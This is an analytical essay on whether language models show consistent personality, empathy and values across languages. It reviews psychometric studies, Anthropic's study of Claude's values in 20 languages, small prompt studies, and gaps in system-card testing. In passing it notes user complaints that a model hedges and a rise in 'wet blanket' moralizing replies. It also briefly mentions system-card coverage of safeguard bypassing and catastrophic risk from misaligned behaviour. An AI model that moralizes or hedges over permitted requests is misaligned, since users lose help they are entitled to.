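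Personality tests written for people work better on newer models, but still not as they do on people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models information about real individuals, such as their earlier survey answers, and had them fill in a Big Five questionnaire as those people. Gemma 4 31B's answers grouped the statements into the expected five traits whatever information it received. But no model reached metric invariance with people, which requires each statement to have the same loading (the strength of its link to the trait) in both groups. More than half of the statements had a different loading, often a stronger one, which means that the simulated people were too consistent. For instance, a simulated extravert might give the extraverted answer to every question, while a real extravert would answer some questions less extravertedly.

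The models did best with detailed and relevant information about a person, such as answers to related psychological tests. They did clearly worse with demographic information alone, and a cultural persona prompt usually contains even less.

Zhang and Ma also tried correcting the models' answers to each statement by the average error for that statement. This removed most of the difference between the models' average trait scores and people's, but hardly improved the match between individual answers. So a model can reproduce a country's average agreeableness without answering as its people do.

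### The case for testing models anyway

In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider invariance the wrong test for simulated people. Human populations often fail it too, so simulations can't be expected to pass, and a pass-or-fail test can't show whether models are improving. They suggest checking whether simulated people's traits change with age as real people's do. By this measure, simulations become more realistic as character descriptions become more detailed.

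This is a good argument for tracking progress, but it does not justify treating a difference between two simulated countries as a difference in personality, because that conclusion depends on invariance. The age comparison could also miss a constant bias. If a model adds half a point to the agreeableness of every character, the age curve has the right shape but is too high, and a comparison between countries depends on the curve's height.

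Serapio-García and colleagues offer the most thorough defence of the questionnaires. They gave each of 18 models two Big Five tests under 1,250 variations of the prompt. Each variation combined one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", with one of five wordings of the instructions and one of five wordings of the rating scale. For GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two tests correlated at 0.90 on average. For models not trained to follow instructions, the correlation was close to zero.

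They also told four models to display particular traits at nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high, and to write social media posts in character. A program then rated the personality expressed in the posts. Its ratings correlated at 0.67 with the models' questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

This can be true even if the profiles of 56 models are mostly bias, because Meyer and colleagues compared different models without assigned personalities, while Serapio-García and colleagues compared different characters played by the same model. A model told to be extremely agreeable describes itself as agreeable and writes agreeable posts because both follow from the instruction. The assigned traits also ranged from "extremely low" to "extremely high", which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among ordinary people, most of whom are somewhere in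 the middle.

The validation therefore supports using a questionnaire to check whether a model has adopted a personality it was given. It offers much less support for using one to infer the personality of a model that was not told what personality to adopt, or was told only to be Korean. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, reports only that measurements are reliable and valid for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". All the tests were in English, which Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

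Models' answers also have more structure than response bias alone would produce. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in their scores. Models at one end of this dimension more readily endorsed statements about feelings, bodily sensations and inner life, while those at the other end preferred socially desirable statements.

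The structure is real, but the questionnaires were not designed to measure it. Scores on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, the usual test of empathy in people, correlated at 0.946 with this dimension. A model that rejects the test's statements about sympathy may therefore just be declining to claim feelings, which is little evidence of whether it would console the grieving man well. If its willingness to claim feelings changed with the language, its empathy score would probably change too.

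This interpretation of the dimension is only partial, because human ratings of what the statements meant, including their social desirability, explained just 22% of the differences in how strongly the statements related to the dimension. A general tendency to choose high or low numbers may also contribute.

The best evidence that a model can contain something like a trait comes from its internal activity, not from questionnaires. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into many distinct features. One feature was active for 202 of 500 agreeable reactions to everyday situations, but only 45 of 500 disagreeable reactions to the same situations. After the researchers reworded all the reactions, the counts were 224 and 64, so the feature does not depend on particular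 words.

Strengthening or weakening such features changed the model's choices in new scenarios and its performance on tests of social skills. Developers can therefore turn a trait up or down in this model, but these results do not show how agreeable the model is without this intervention, or whether the same feature works in another language.

### Do scenario tests escape these problems?

Scenarios avoid some of the problems with self-report questions. A question about what to do after missing a penalty does not require the model to claim feelings, and its answers may be less obviously flattering. But multiple-choice scenarios are also open to response bias, because a model may tend to pick the first answer or the letter B. If the most agreeable answer always comes first, a model that tends to pick first answers will seem agreeable. Meyer and colleagues found the same problem in choices between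 lotteries, where a model that tends to pick option B will seem risk-seeking if B is always the risky option.

Models can favor an answer because of its position in the list. The remedy is to repeat every question with the answers in a different order. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same position up to 92% of the time. Telling models that the order is random does not fix this. Repeating a question in the same order does not help either, because the preference is the same each time.

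GYROval measures cultural values with scenarios that have two defensible answers. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models in English and also tested 11 of them in Russian. The models' ranking stayed much the same across languages, topics and assigned roles, although framing could move their scores by more than 20% of the scale.

Stable rankings help someone choose between models, but they are less useful for studying culture, because a ranking stays the same if every model's score shifts by the same amount in Russian. Such a shift could be cultural, or the Russian translation could make one of the answers sound better.

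Scenario tests and questionnaires do not agree either. Contreras wrote both kinds of item about the same behaviours, and the resulting rankings of the models were unrelated (a correlation of −0.07). Didenko and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier benchmark, STONIC, which compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with what they wrote in response to situations and found a median correlation of 0.04. At least one format must not be measuring what it is supposed to measure. Even if the two agreed, that would not show whether either reflects how models behave in real conversations.

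### Which cross-cultural findings remain?

If we set the questionnaires aside, we lose most of the evidence that a model is more extraverted, anxious or conscientious in one language than in another. Some odd results also become easier to explain. For example, GPT-4o and ERNIE rated both excitement and calm as more desirable in English than in Chinese. A tendency to give higher ratings in English would produce this result even if the models favoured the same emotions in both languages.

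Findings about what models write do not depend on these tests. A Ukrainian speaker found Gemini's and Llama's replies less empathetic and less natural in Ukrainian than in English, and native Korean speakers saw large differences between models' replies in Korean. Cultural persona prompts also change the text, often towards clichés such as Dutch bicycle tours and talk of filial piety. The findings on GPT-5.2 in English and Japanese also hold if the model judge was equally strict in both languages.

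Multiple-choice results are evidence of intermediate strength. GPT's preference for the family-centred insurance slogan in Chinese is worth taking seriously if the researchers varied the order of the slogans. The Korean finding that models choose overlong replies is weaker because the options always came in the same order.

Questionnaires are still appropriate when the goal is to generate the answers themselves, as when a company wants to simulate a survey of Brazilians. The company can compare the model's answer to each statement with real Brazilians' answers, without deciding whether the model has a personality.

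## What is known about deployed assistants, and why is so little of this tested?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from prompts that researchers wrote. In July 2026, Anthropic published a study of its assistant Claude's replies to real users in 20 languages. It measures the values those replies express, which overlap only partly with personality and empathy.

### From 3,307 values to four scales

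Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* draws on a sample of 309,815 conversations from Claude.ai, all of them involving subjective requests, such as how to handle a conflict with a friend. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The sample included three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language.

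The list of values came from Anthropic's earlier study, *Values in the Wild* (2025), which used language models to extract 3,307 values, such as "helpfulness" and "professionalism", from real conversations. For the new study, the researchers merged values with similar meanings until 339 were left. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then marked which of the 339 values appeared in the replies in each new conversation.

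Each conversation therefore became a row of 339 yes-or-no answers. A statistical technique called dimensionality reduction then looked for values that tend to occur together. Replies marked as warm, for example, were often also marked as encouraging and positive, and less often as rigorous and accurate. This pattern became a scale from warmth to rigor, and three other patterns became scales in the same way:

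| Scale | Values that count heavily at each end | Languages furthest towards each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to caution | Accommodation, adaptability / responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic / English |
| Warmth to rigor | Positive framing, encouragement / accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic / English and Russian |
| Depth to brevity | Nuance, critical thinking / brevity, compliance | English / Arabic |
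| Candor to execution | Honesty, intellectual humility / results orientation, optimization | Dutch / Indonesian |

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude expressed warmth through polite language, humor and praise for the user's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and might come away with different ideas of how good it is.

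Some of this could come from the users. If Hindi speakers asked for help with poems more often, and Claude was warmer about poems than about spreadsheets, its replies would be warmer in Hindi for that reason alone. The researchers therefore controlled statistically for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

These controls leave out age, profession and region, which Anthropic lists as factors it has yet to study. People who use Claude in Hindi may differ from those who use it in Russian in all three. The last control may also remove too much. If Arabic speakers write more warmly and Claude answers in kind, they do receive warmer replies, but the adjustment removes part of that difference.

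### How large are the differences?

A position on a scale is a distance from the average of all the conversations, in standard deviations. Anthropic gives these figures for the models:

| Scale | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to caution | 0.14 towards deference | 0.09 towards deference | 0.24 towards caution |
| Depth to brevity | 0.14 towards brevity | 0.08 towards brevity | 0.23 towards depth |

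Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 lean in opposite directions on the first scale, so the gap between them is 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be more deferential than a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for two identical models. The choice of model accounts for only about 3% of the variation on this scale. Anthropic also describes the differences between models as small compared with those between conversations.

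On the warmth scale, Sonnet 4.6 leans 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 leans 0.10 towards rigor. These two models and Opus 4.7 each supplied a third of the conversations, so the three positions should average zero. That would put Opus 4.7 at about 0.07 towards rigor, slightly less than Opus 4.6, although Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7 leans most towards rigor.

The article's text gives the order of the languages but not the sizes of the differences between them. It does say that languages differ most on warmth and candor, and least on deference and depth. Anthropic calls the variation meaningful, but the sample is large enough to detect even very small differences. Each language has about 15,500 conversations, enough to estimate its average to within about 0.016 standard deviations.

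The zero point is the average of 20 languages, weighted equally regardless of how many people use them. "Warm in Hindi" therefore means warmer than that average, and Claude's English replies could still be friendly by any ordinary standard.

### What the scales can miss

Together, the four scales account for 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the controls. The share explained by language is a separate figure and could be much smaller. The other 85% includes any differences the scales do not measure. For example, Claude could ask grieving users more follow-up questions in one language than in another, and none of the scales would show it.

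A single scale also cannot show which of its two ends changed. If Hindi replies score closer to warmth, they may contain more encouragement, fewer corrections or both. A user with a bad business plan would mind the missing corrections much more than the extra encouragement. The Decoder adds that two of the scales do not pair true opposites, since depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution.

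Sonnet 4.6 labelled its own replies and those of two related models. Anthropic checked the method by manual review and by translating 800 conversations into eight languages. Translation is a good test because the content stays the same, so the labels should too. But it could miss errors that arise only in text originally written in Hindi. If Hindi speakers routinely use certain polite phrases, the labeller might count them as warmth. Model judges have already been unreliable on Ukrainian replies, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic does not rule out some remaining bias. In *Values in the Wild*, human reviewers found that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time, but that study used a different list and an earlier model.

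Anthropic also argues that the profiles match what people say about the models. Users had complained that Opus 4.7 hedges, and the company had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm when launching it. The Decoder objects that a match with the company's own descriptions is not an independent check. The users' comments are better support, although they concern differences between models, not between languages.

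Expressed values are only a proxy for personality and empathy. The warm end of the scale resembles agreeableness, but it gives heavy weight to positive framing and encouragement, so a reply such as "You're stronger than you think, and brighter days will come!" might score as warmer than one that dwells on how exhausting it is to sit at a desk after your father's death. The second reply shows more understanding and would score higher on interpretation under EPITOME. This idea of warmth also seems closer to that of American sympathy cards than German ones. The researchers also did not ask users how the replies had made them feel, though Anthropic plans to study the effect on users' wellbeing and trust.

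### Where the differences might come from

Anthropic does not know the cause. It suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of data. Training data that consists largely of professional writing could also make Claude more businesslike in a given language. Claude may also be following the conversational norms of each language.

One pattern weakly supports the first explanation. Claude's responses show more caution, rigor, depth and candor in English, and less of all four in Arabic. Opus 4.7, the newest of the three models, differs from the other two in the same direction as English. The training that gave Opus 4.7 its character may have had the strongest effect in English. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the models differ more on deference and depth than on warmth, while the languages differ least on deference and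 depth. The 5,000 conversations per model and language are enough to test the idea by checking whether Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 are more alike in Arabic than in English.

### Twelve prompts in six languages

Real conversations are hard to compare across languages because no two users send the same message. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by sending Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts in English, French, German, Italian, Romanian and Spanish. She ran each prompt three times per language in April 2026, producing 216 replies. Baluta, an independent researcher who assessed language proficiency for the US government for 12 years, translated the prompts and judged the replies herself. She examined five of the 12 prompts in detail.

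When one prompt asked for emotional support, Claude's replies in all six languages recommended listening, avoided playing down the problem, raised the possibility of self-harm directly and suggested professional help. Baluta found little difference in vocabulary, though she had expected warmer words in Italian and Spanish than in German. The framing differed somewhat, with the Italian replies emphasising staying close and reasoning together, and the Spanish ones emphasising *acompañamiento*, or accompanying somebody through a difficulty.

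Only the German replies included a telephone number for a crisis line. Baluta connects this with German trust in institutions. A simpler explanation for the Spanish, English and French replies is that these languages are spoken in many countries with different crisis lines, so the language alone doesn't determine which number to give. That would not explain why the Italian and Romanian replies also lacked a number. Someone in crisis writing in Italian would have received less practical help than someone writing in German, and this matters more than a slightly cooler tone.

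Another prompt asked how to honour an elderly relative who had died. The Romanian replies never mentioned the *parastas* (an Orthodox memorial service), *pomană* (food or alms given in memory of the dead) or *coliva* (a sweet wheat dish for the occasion). Baluta concludes that they read like a translation of an English template. Her own description of the replies is more favourable than that conclusion. The Romanian ones put the dead person's faith first and advised telling neighbours and former colleagues, while the German ones began with personal memories and listed religion as one of several options. The user had also not said that the family was Orthodox, but it is still fair to expect the most common Romanian customs to appear somewhere among the suggestions.

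Some of the other findings are weak. French replies averaged 30% more words than German ones (266 versus 205), which Baluta thinks may mean that French speakers get more information. But German compounds are single words ("learning rate" is *Lernrate* in German and *taux d'apprentissage* in French), so the same content can take fewer words. German replies also used lists less often than French ones (63.9% versus 75%), which she relates to German academic prose. But that is a difference of only four replies out of 36 per language, and Romanian had the same figure as German.

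The article contains conflicting accounts of the replies to a deliberately vague prompt, in which the user asks for advice because unnamed people have suggested staying away from an unnamed event. According to the results section, German replies asked for clarification, while Spanish replies chose an interpretation without saying so and gave advice. According to the discussion, the Spanish replies set out several interpretations and also asked for clarification.

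Official assessments on the proficiency scale that Baluta uses normally require two certified assessors, and she acknowledges that nobody else checked her judgements. A second assessor might have caught this contradiction, or doubted that comparing machine learning to a game of darts is typically German. She used Claude through its programming interface, without the instructions that a company can add to a chat product, so people using an app may get somewhat different replies. Her study complements Anthropic's, but neither can confirm the other because hers does not cover Hindi, Arabic or Russian.

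### What companies test before a release

AI companies publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each major release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that output quality varies by language, and its multilingual section covers three tests, GMMLU, MILU and INCLUDE. All three use multiple-choice questions about knowledge, and MILU concentrates on Indian languages. They can show whether Claude answers exam questions correctly in Hindi, but they don't test how it comforts a Hindi speaker who is upset. The card also lists results for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers programming languages rather than human ones.

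Anthropic does test Claude's manner. The same card has sections on character traits and on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. It also reports that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, were slightly more common than in Sonnet 4.6. The card lists these tests separately from the multilingual ones, but Anthropic may still have run some of them in other languages. Anthropic's July study mentions that the company's system cards already show differences between languages in how Claude handles sensitive requests.

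OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about safety, which cover hacking, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, alignment, monitoring, behaviour in browsers and workplaces, and high-risk requests. None mentions languages, warmth or empathy. The tests closest to empathy examine how the model responds when signs of self-harm emerge gradually over a conversation, and whether it avoids encouraging users under 18 to rely on it emotionally. OpenAI reports improvements on both. These tests are worthwhile, but a model could pass them and still sound cold in some languages, such as Polish.

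Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* has a table comparing models on 14 benchmarks, including coding, robotics, protein design and office work. None of them tests multilingual ability, warmth or empathy. This is not surprising for a model sold for difficult technical work, and a company may run many tests that it doesn't put on a product page.

### Why is there so little testing?

No company has published a reason for leaving such tests out of its system cards. The facts behind the usual explanations are mostly on record, but the step from each fact to the missing tests is an inference:

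| Possible reason | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Native raters are expensive | Baluta worked alone because a second assessor was not feasible | Cost also deters companies |
| Nobody has agreed on a target | Anthropic has not specified how Claude's values should vary by language | Companies avoid tests that have no pass mark |
| Safety tests aim at severe harm | Summaries of system cards concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control | This leaves less effort for tone |
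| Models change quickly | Anthropic released models at least five times in five months | Slow tests with human raters seem pointless |
| Academic tests use older models | Articles often appear after the model has a successor | Companies disregard the results |
| Outsiders cannot see conversations | Independent studies of Claude rely on prompts the researchers wrote | More researchers would study the variation if they had access |

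**Cost** is a convincing reason for independent researchers to test so little of this, but a poor one for companies. A study needs about 400 replies in each language for a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two languages. Covering 20 languages with two raters per reply would require 16,000 ratings, or 800 hours of work at three minutes each. Anthropic already pays people through data-work platforms to compare Claude's replies and test its safety, so it could afford this. Getting raters who work in Hindi and Russian to apply the same standard of warmth would be harder than funding the work.

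**The lack of an agreed target** probably matters more. A developer who tests replies about suicide knows which replies are wrong, but developers have no similar agreement about how warm a reply in Hindi should be. Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to express, names warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't specify how they should differ between languages. Anthropic also says it doesn't know what kinds of variation users want, or how much is desirable. The lack of a target is a better explanation for why no card reports a pass or a fail than for why companies don't measure the variation at all. The July study shows that a company can measure it before deciding what to do about it.

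The summaries are mostly about severe harm. In the Fable 5.1 summary, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" and reported that the model had the strongest hacking abilities of any it had released. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the next card section by section and covers biological threats, autonomy and hacking before anything about ordinary conversation. The law has a similar emphasis, and Anthropic has a compliance framework for systemic risks under rules in California and the European Union.

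These tests don't necessarily crowd out the others. The Sonnet 5 card is more than 140 pages long and covers chart reading, financial analysis and Claude's attitude to its own circumstances, so a few pages on tone in Hindi would fit. It seems more likely that no regulator and too few customers have asked for such tests, but this too is an inference.

**Developers release new models** every few weeks or months. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for each of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It released another version on 9 November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September and by the end of that month had added appendices on two more models and a new kind of agent.

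By the time Anthropic published its study of values on 13 July, it had already released successors to all three models in the study. Such delays are less of a problem for automated tests, because a company can rerun them overnight. A panel of native speakers has to read new replies each time, which could take longer than the gap between two releases.

Academic research falls further behind. Niszczota and colleagues tested GPT-4 in August 2023 and published in 2025, while Dey and colleagues' 2025 benchmark article covered three small models from 2024. A company can say it has since fixed whatever the researchers found, and outsiders then have to repeat the tests to check. Baluta wrote up her results in the month she collected them, but she did so by working alone. Even so, Anthropic released Sonnet 5, the successor to the model she tested, about two months later.

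**Closed conversation logs** limit what outsiders can learn, however fast they work. Anyone can send Claude test prompts, as Baluta did. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026), another independent study, put 55 World Values Survey items to Claude, both as survey questions and as requests for advice. But such prompts only approximate what people write when they are upset. There is good reason to keep the real messages private, since people tell assistants about their illnesses and marriages. However, this means independent Hindi speakers cannot read the conversations in Anthropic's sample and judge whether the replies labelled as warm sound warm to them.

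Anthropic has proposed measuring each model's values before and after release to detect unexpected changes. Claude can do the labelling, which would make this cheap enough to repeat for every new model, but any mistake Claude makes in judging warmth in Hindi would recur each time.

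## Should a model express the same personality and empathy everywhere?

Anthropic can measure whether Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian, but somebody has to decide whether it should be. A developer could have a model behave identically in all languages, match each country's average personality, follow local norms of conversation, or adapt to the individual user's preference. Most tests already score models against one of these targets. Gupta and colleagues' consistency score rewards identical behaviour, CulturalPersonas rewards closeness to a sample of people from the country, and the Korean discourse completion task rewards the replies Koreans tend to choose.

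### One message and three replies

Suppose the man whose father has died writes to an assistant in Polish, and the model could send him any of these replies (in translation):

- **Warm:** "I feel so sad for you. It must be exhausting to sit at a desk as if nothing had happened. What happened today?"
- **Practical:** "Please accept my condolences. Ask your manager for a few days of leave and keep regular hours of sleep."
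- **Neighbourly:** "That's terrible. I'd be a wreck too, and I never know what to say at times like this."

Suppose also that the model sends English speakers the warm reply and that most Polish readers prefer the practical one. Suppose, too, that this man has told the model he wants to talk about his father and has had enough advice. The neighbourly reply is roughly what an average acquaintance might write.

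| Target | Warm | Practical | Neighbourly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical behaviour | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| National average | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Local norms | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| This man's preference | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The warm reply passes for two unrelated reasons, one of which is that English speakers get the same reply. If the user had asked for help with a letter to his manager instead, that would be the only reason it passed.

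### Identical behaviour

The best argument for identical behaviour is fairness. Two people with the same bad business plan should hear about the same weaknesses, whether they write in Hindi or in Russian. Developers can also check for consistency without first working out what people in each culture want.

The main objection to a shared standard is that the same words can affect people differently. A question about feelings may comfort one bereaved person and burden another. The standard would also probably come from English. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* raises a related worry, that widely used AI systems could nudge everyone towards similar views, although it presents this as an open question. Manners could also become more alike if millions of people got used to American-style consolation.

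"Identical" can also mean either the same wording or the same impression on readers. A model that tried to seem equally caring to Polish and American readers might have to write different replies. The fairness argument is strongest for the substance of a reply, such as facts, criticism and safety information, and much weaker for tone. An Italian speaker in crisis needs a helpline number as much as a German speaker does.

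### The national average

Psychologists have already collected national personality averages, so a developer can calculate how far a model is from them. But these averages are an odd target for an assistant, because people do not want a helper as neurotic as the average person in their country. An anxious patient, for example, does not look for an equally anxious nurse.

Matching national averages on other traits would be similarly absurd. In the 56-nation survey, Japanese respondents rated themselves 1.2 standard deviations less conscientious than Americans did, so a model that matched both averages would be more careless when it worked for Japanese users. Poland came 60th of 63 countries in the empathy ranking, but someone who rates himself as unsympathetic may still want sympathy when his father dies. The averages also may not be comparable across countries.

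A country's average personality matters when a model simulates its population. A health ministry that tests a leaflet on simulated Brazilians needs some of them to be anxious, careless or rude, because some real Brazilians are. If they were all calm and kind, the leaflet would seem to work better than it does. The ministry also needs the right spread of personalities, since a thousand copies of the average Brazilian would be nearly as misleading.

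The two uses call for different prompts. In *Cultural Prompting Improves the Empathy and Cultural Responsiveness of GPT-Generated Therapy Responses*, Xie, Zhai and colleagues (2025) quote an instruction from earlier research that tells the model it is "an average human being born in" a given country and is answering a survey. For their own chatbot, they wrote an instruction to consider the user's Chinese cultural background, so that the model speaks to a member of the culture rather than posing as one. CulturalPersonas uses a survey-style prompt.

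### Local norms of conversation

People learn from childhood how to offer condolences, give criticism or turn down food, and a model that ignores these conventions can sound rude or insincere even when the content of its reply is the same. Xie, Zhai and colleagues provide some evidence that following such conventions helps. They had 36 Chinese Americans rate replies to messages from people caring for a family member. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote replies in Chinese, with and without an instruction about Chinese culture.

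The instruction raised GPT-4o's average empathy rating from 3.52 to 3.94 on a five-point scale, and its cultural relevance rating from 2.96 to 3.63. Of the 36 participants, 19 liked this version best and only five preferred GPT-4o without the instruction. DeepSeek's empathy rating barely changed (3.39 and 3.41), so the same instruction can work for one model and do little for another.

One message was about a hard decision involving the writer's mother. Without the instruction, GPT-4o replied that it was "completely normal to feel uncertain in a situation like this". With the instruction, GPT-4o wrote, "Your sense of duty and filial piety are clear." The same words looked like a stereotype in Llama's replies to Malik and colleagues' Confucian users. The phrase fits here because the writer is torn over a duty to a parent, but it would be a cliché in a reply to someone who can't sleep.

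We can't infer from the experiment how often GPT-4o would make that mistake, because the researchers chose 45 of 144 messages for their rich cultural content and left out general ones such as "I am too stressed". The instruction may be unhelpful or even grating in replies to ordinary messages.

The main objection to having a model follow local norms is that a norm can be bad for the user. If people in some place avoid mentioning depression, a model that does the same may never suggest treatment. Norms also describe what most people do, and a particular user may differ from the majority.

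### The individual user's preference

A model can ask users which style they prefer, or let them choose one, instead of guessing from the groups they belong to. *Mind the Style* (2026) found tentative signs that men and women differ in how sensitive they are to a chatbot's friendliness, but it advises against assigning a style by gender and recommends letting users adjust or override the style. The same reasoning applies to nationality. *Rethinking AI cultural alignment* (2025) argues more broadly for letting users shape the values a system follows instead of imposing standard ones.

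But people can prefer a worse assistant. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was objectively worse. People can also worry about the support they want from AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used an AI interviewer to talk to Claude users in 159 countries. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times more likely to fear becoming dependent on it, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

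A model needs a default tone because a new user has not expressed a preference, and someone who is grieving is unlikely to start by changing the settings. Local norms are a reasonable first guess, provided the model drops that guess as soon as the user indicates that they want something else.

### What users say they want

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people about their ideal AI. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to control it and to feel connected to it, then chose between pairs of descriptions. The percentages below are calculated from the average scores for those choices.

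| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| AI should have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| AI should maintain a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| AI should behave differently across situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |

The Chinese participants rated connection higher than the Americans did but control lower, so a habit of giving high ratings can't explain their answers. In the last row, most European Americans wanted an AI that behaves consistently and nearly all the Chinese participants did not, so the wish for one steady character everywhere may be partly cultural. However, the question was about consistency across situations, not across languages.

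The survey was also about AI in general. Each participant read about one of six imagined systems, such as a wildlife monitor or a factory inspector, and only one of the six dealt with people's health and well-being. Ge and colleagues acknowledge they do not know whether the stated preferences predict how people behave with a real system.

Folk, Wu and Heine asked about social chatbots in two studies with 1,659 participants: 675 students in Canada, of East Asian or European descent, and 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Setionago (2025) reports in *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* that the East Asian groups expected to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot more than the Western groups did. They also attributed human qualities to technology more readily, which accounted for part of the difference.

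Grouping China and Japan as "East Asian" hides differences between their results. Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than talking to a stranger, while Americans expected the opposite. When participants read about somebody who had bonded with a conversation partner, Americans approved less if the partner was a chatbot than if it was human. Chinese participants approved about equally in both cases, but Japanese participants responded much like Americans. These studies measure expectations, since no participant talked to a chatbot.

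In live conversations, Japanese users seem less enthusiastic about humanlike chatbots. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The researchers varied the chatbot's surface features (a name, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times) separately from its sociability (empathy, warmth and friendly follow-up questions). More humanlike versions increased trust and the wish to use the chatbot again in Brazil, but in Japan a humanlike surface without the added sociability reduced both.

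The Japanese result, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe as a backlash against humanlike design, is poor evidence that Japanese users dislike an empathetic chatbot, because the version that did worse had the name and the emoji but no extra warmth. The result may also be partly chance. Comparing three versions with the plainest one, on six outcomes in six countries, makes 108 comparisons, and about five would be statistically significant even if the design had no effect. The researchers call the country results exploratory.

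In the experiment closest to emotional support, Lee, Yang and colleagues (*AI chatbots in mental Health*, 2026) showed 394 people in the United States and 401 in China transcripts in which someone discusses anxiety or depression with ChatGPT. Petrova (*Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use*, 2026) reports that emojis lowered the Americans' ratings of the information. When the person in the transcript shared painful feelings, emojis also made Americans less willing to use the chatbot. Longer conversations raised their ratings on every measure.

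The Chinese participants gave high ratings whatever the transcript looked like. Many of their answers were already at the top of the scale and could not show a preference, so the data do not establish Petrova's claim that they did not care about the emojis. They also read Chinese translations of ChatGPT's English replies, because its own Chinese replies were longer and more detailed. This made the transcripts comparable, but the Chinese participants did not rate the kind of reply they would normally get.

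Preferences therefore seem to differ between countries, but developers can't learn from these studies how warm a reply to a grieving person should be in any particular country. Americans' dislike of emojis suggests that adding signs of friendliness can make a reply worse.

### Country as a stand-in for culture

All these comparisons sort people by country or ancestry, which is often not how people see their own culture. van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, asked 5,629 people in 13 countries which three of 19 identities matter most when they think about culture. Only 36% included nationality, fewer than chose religion or tradition (48%) or family (39%). In Nigeria, 70% chose ethnicity or tribe and 27% chose nationality, so a model that adapts to "Nigerians" is adapting to a group that many of its members consider secondary.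 (All the Nigerian respondents were under 35, and older people may answer differently.)

A national profile fits minorities badly. In the survey by Ge and colleagues, African Americans rated connection with AI 0.52 points higher than European Americans did and 0.68 points lower than Chinese participants did. A single setting for all Americans would mostly reflect the majority and miss the difference between the two American groups.

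Migrants' preferences are even harder to predict. The participants who liked GPT-4o's Chinese-style replies had lived in the United States for 21 years on average, so a model that relied on their location would have misjudged what they liked. Ancestry is also an unreliable guide. Among the East Asian students in Canada, those born there expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot less than those born elsewhere did.

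Language is always available as a cue to a user's culture, but it is ambiguous. A message in Spanish may come from Mexico, Spain or Chicago, and a Pole who works in Dublin may write in English. Models also use the cue inconsistently. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o, asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, answered orange. When the question mentioned Japan, where the common variety is green, it answered green, so it had the local knowledge but did not use it when the language was the only cue.

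Names and other cues about a user's background have the same weakness. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) warns that researchers can reach different conclusions depending on which cue they use.

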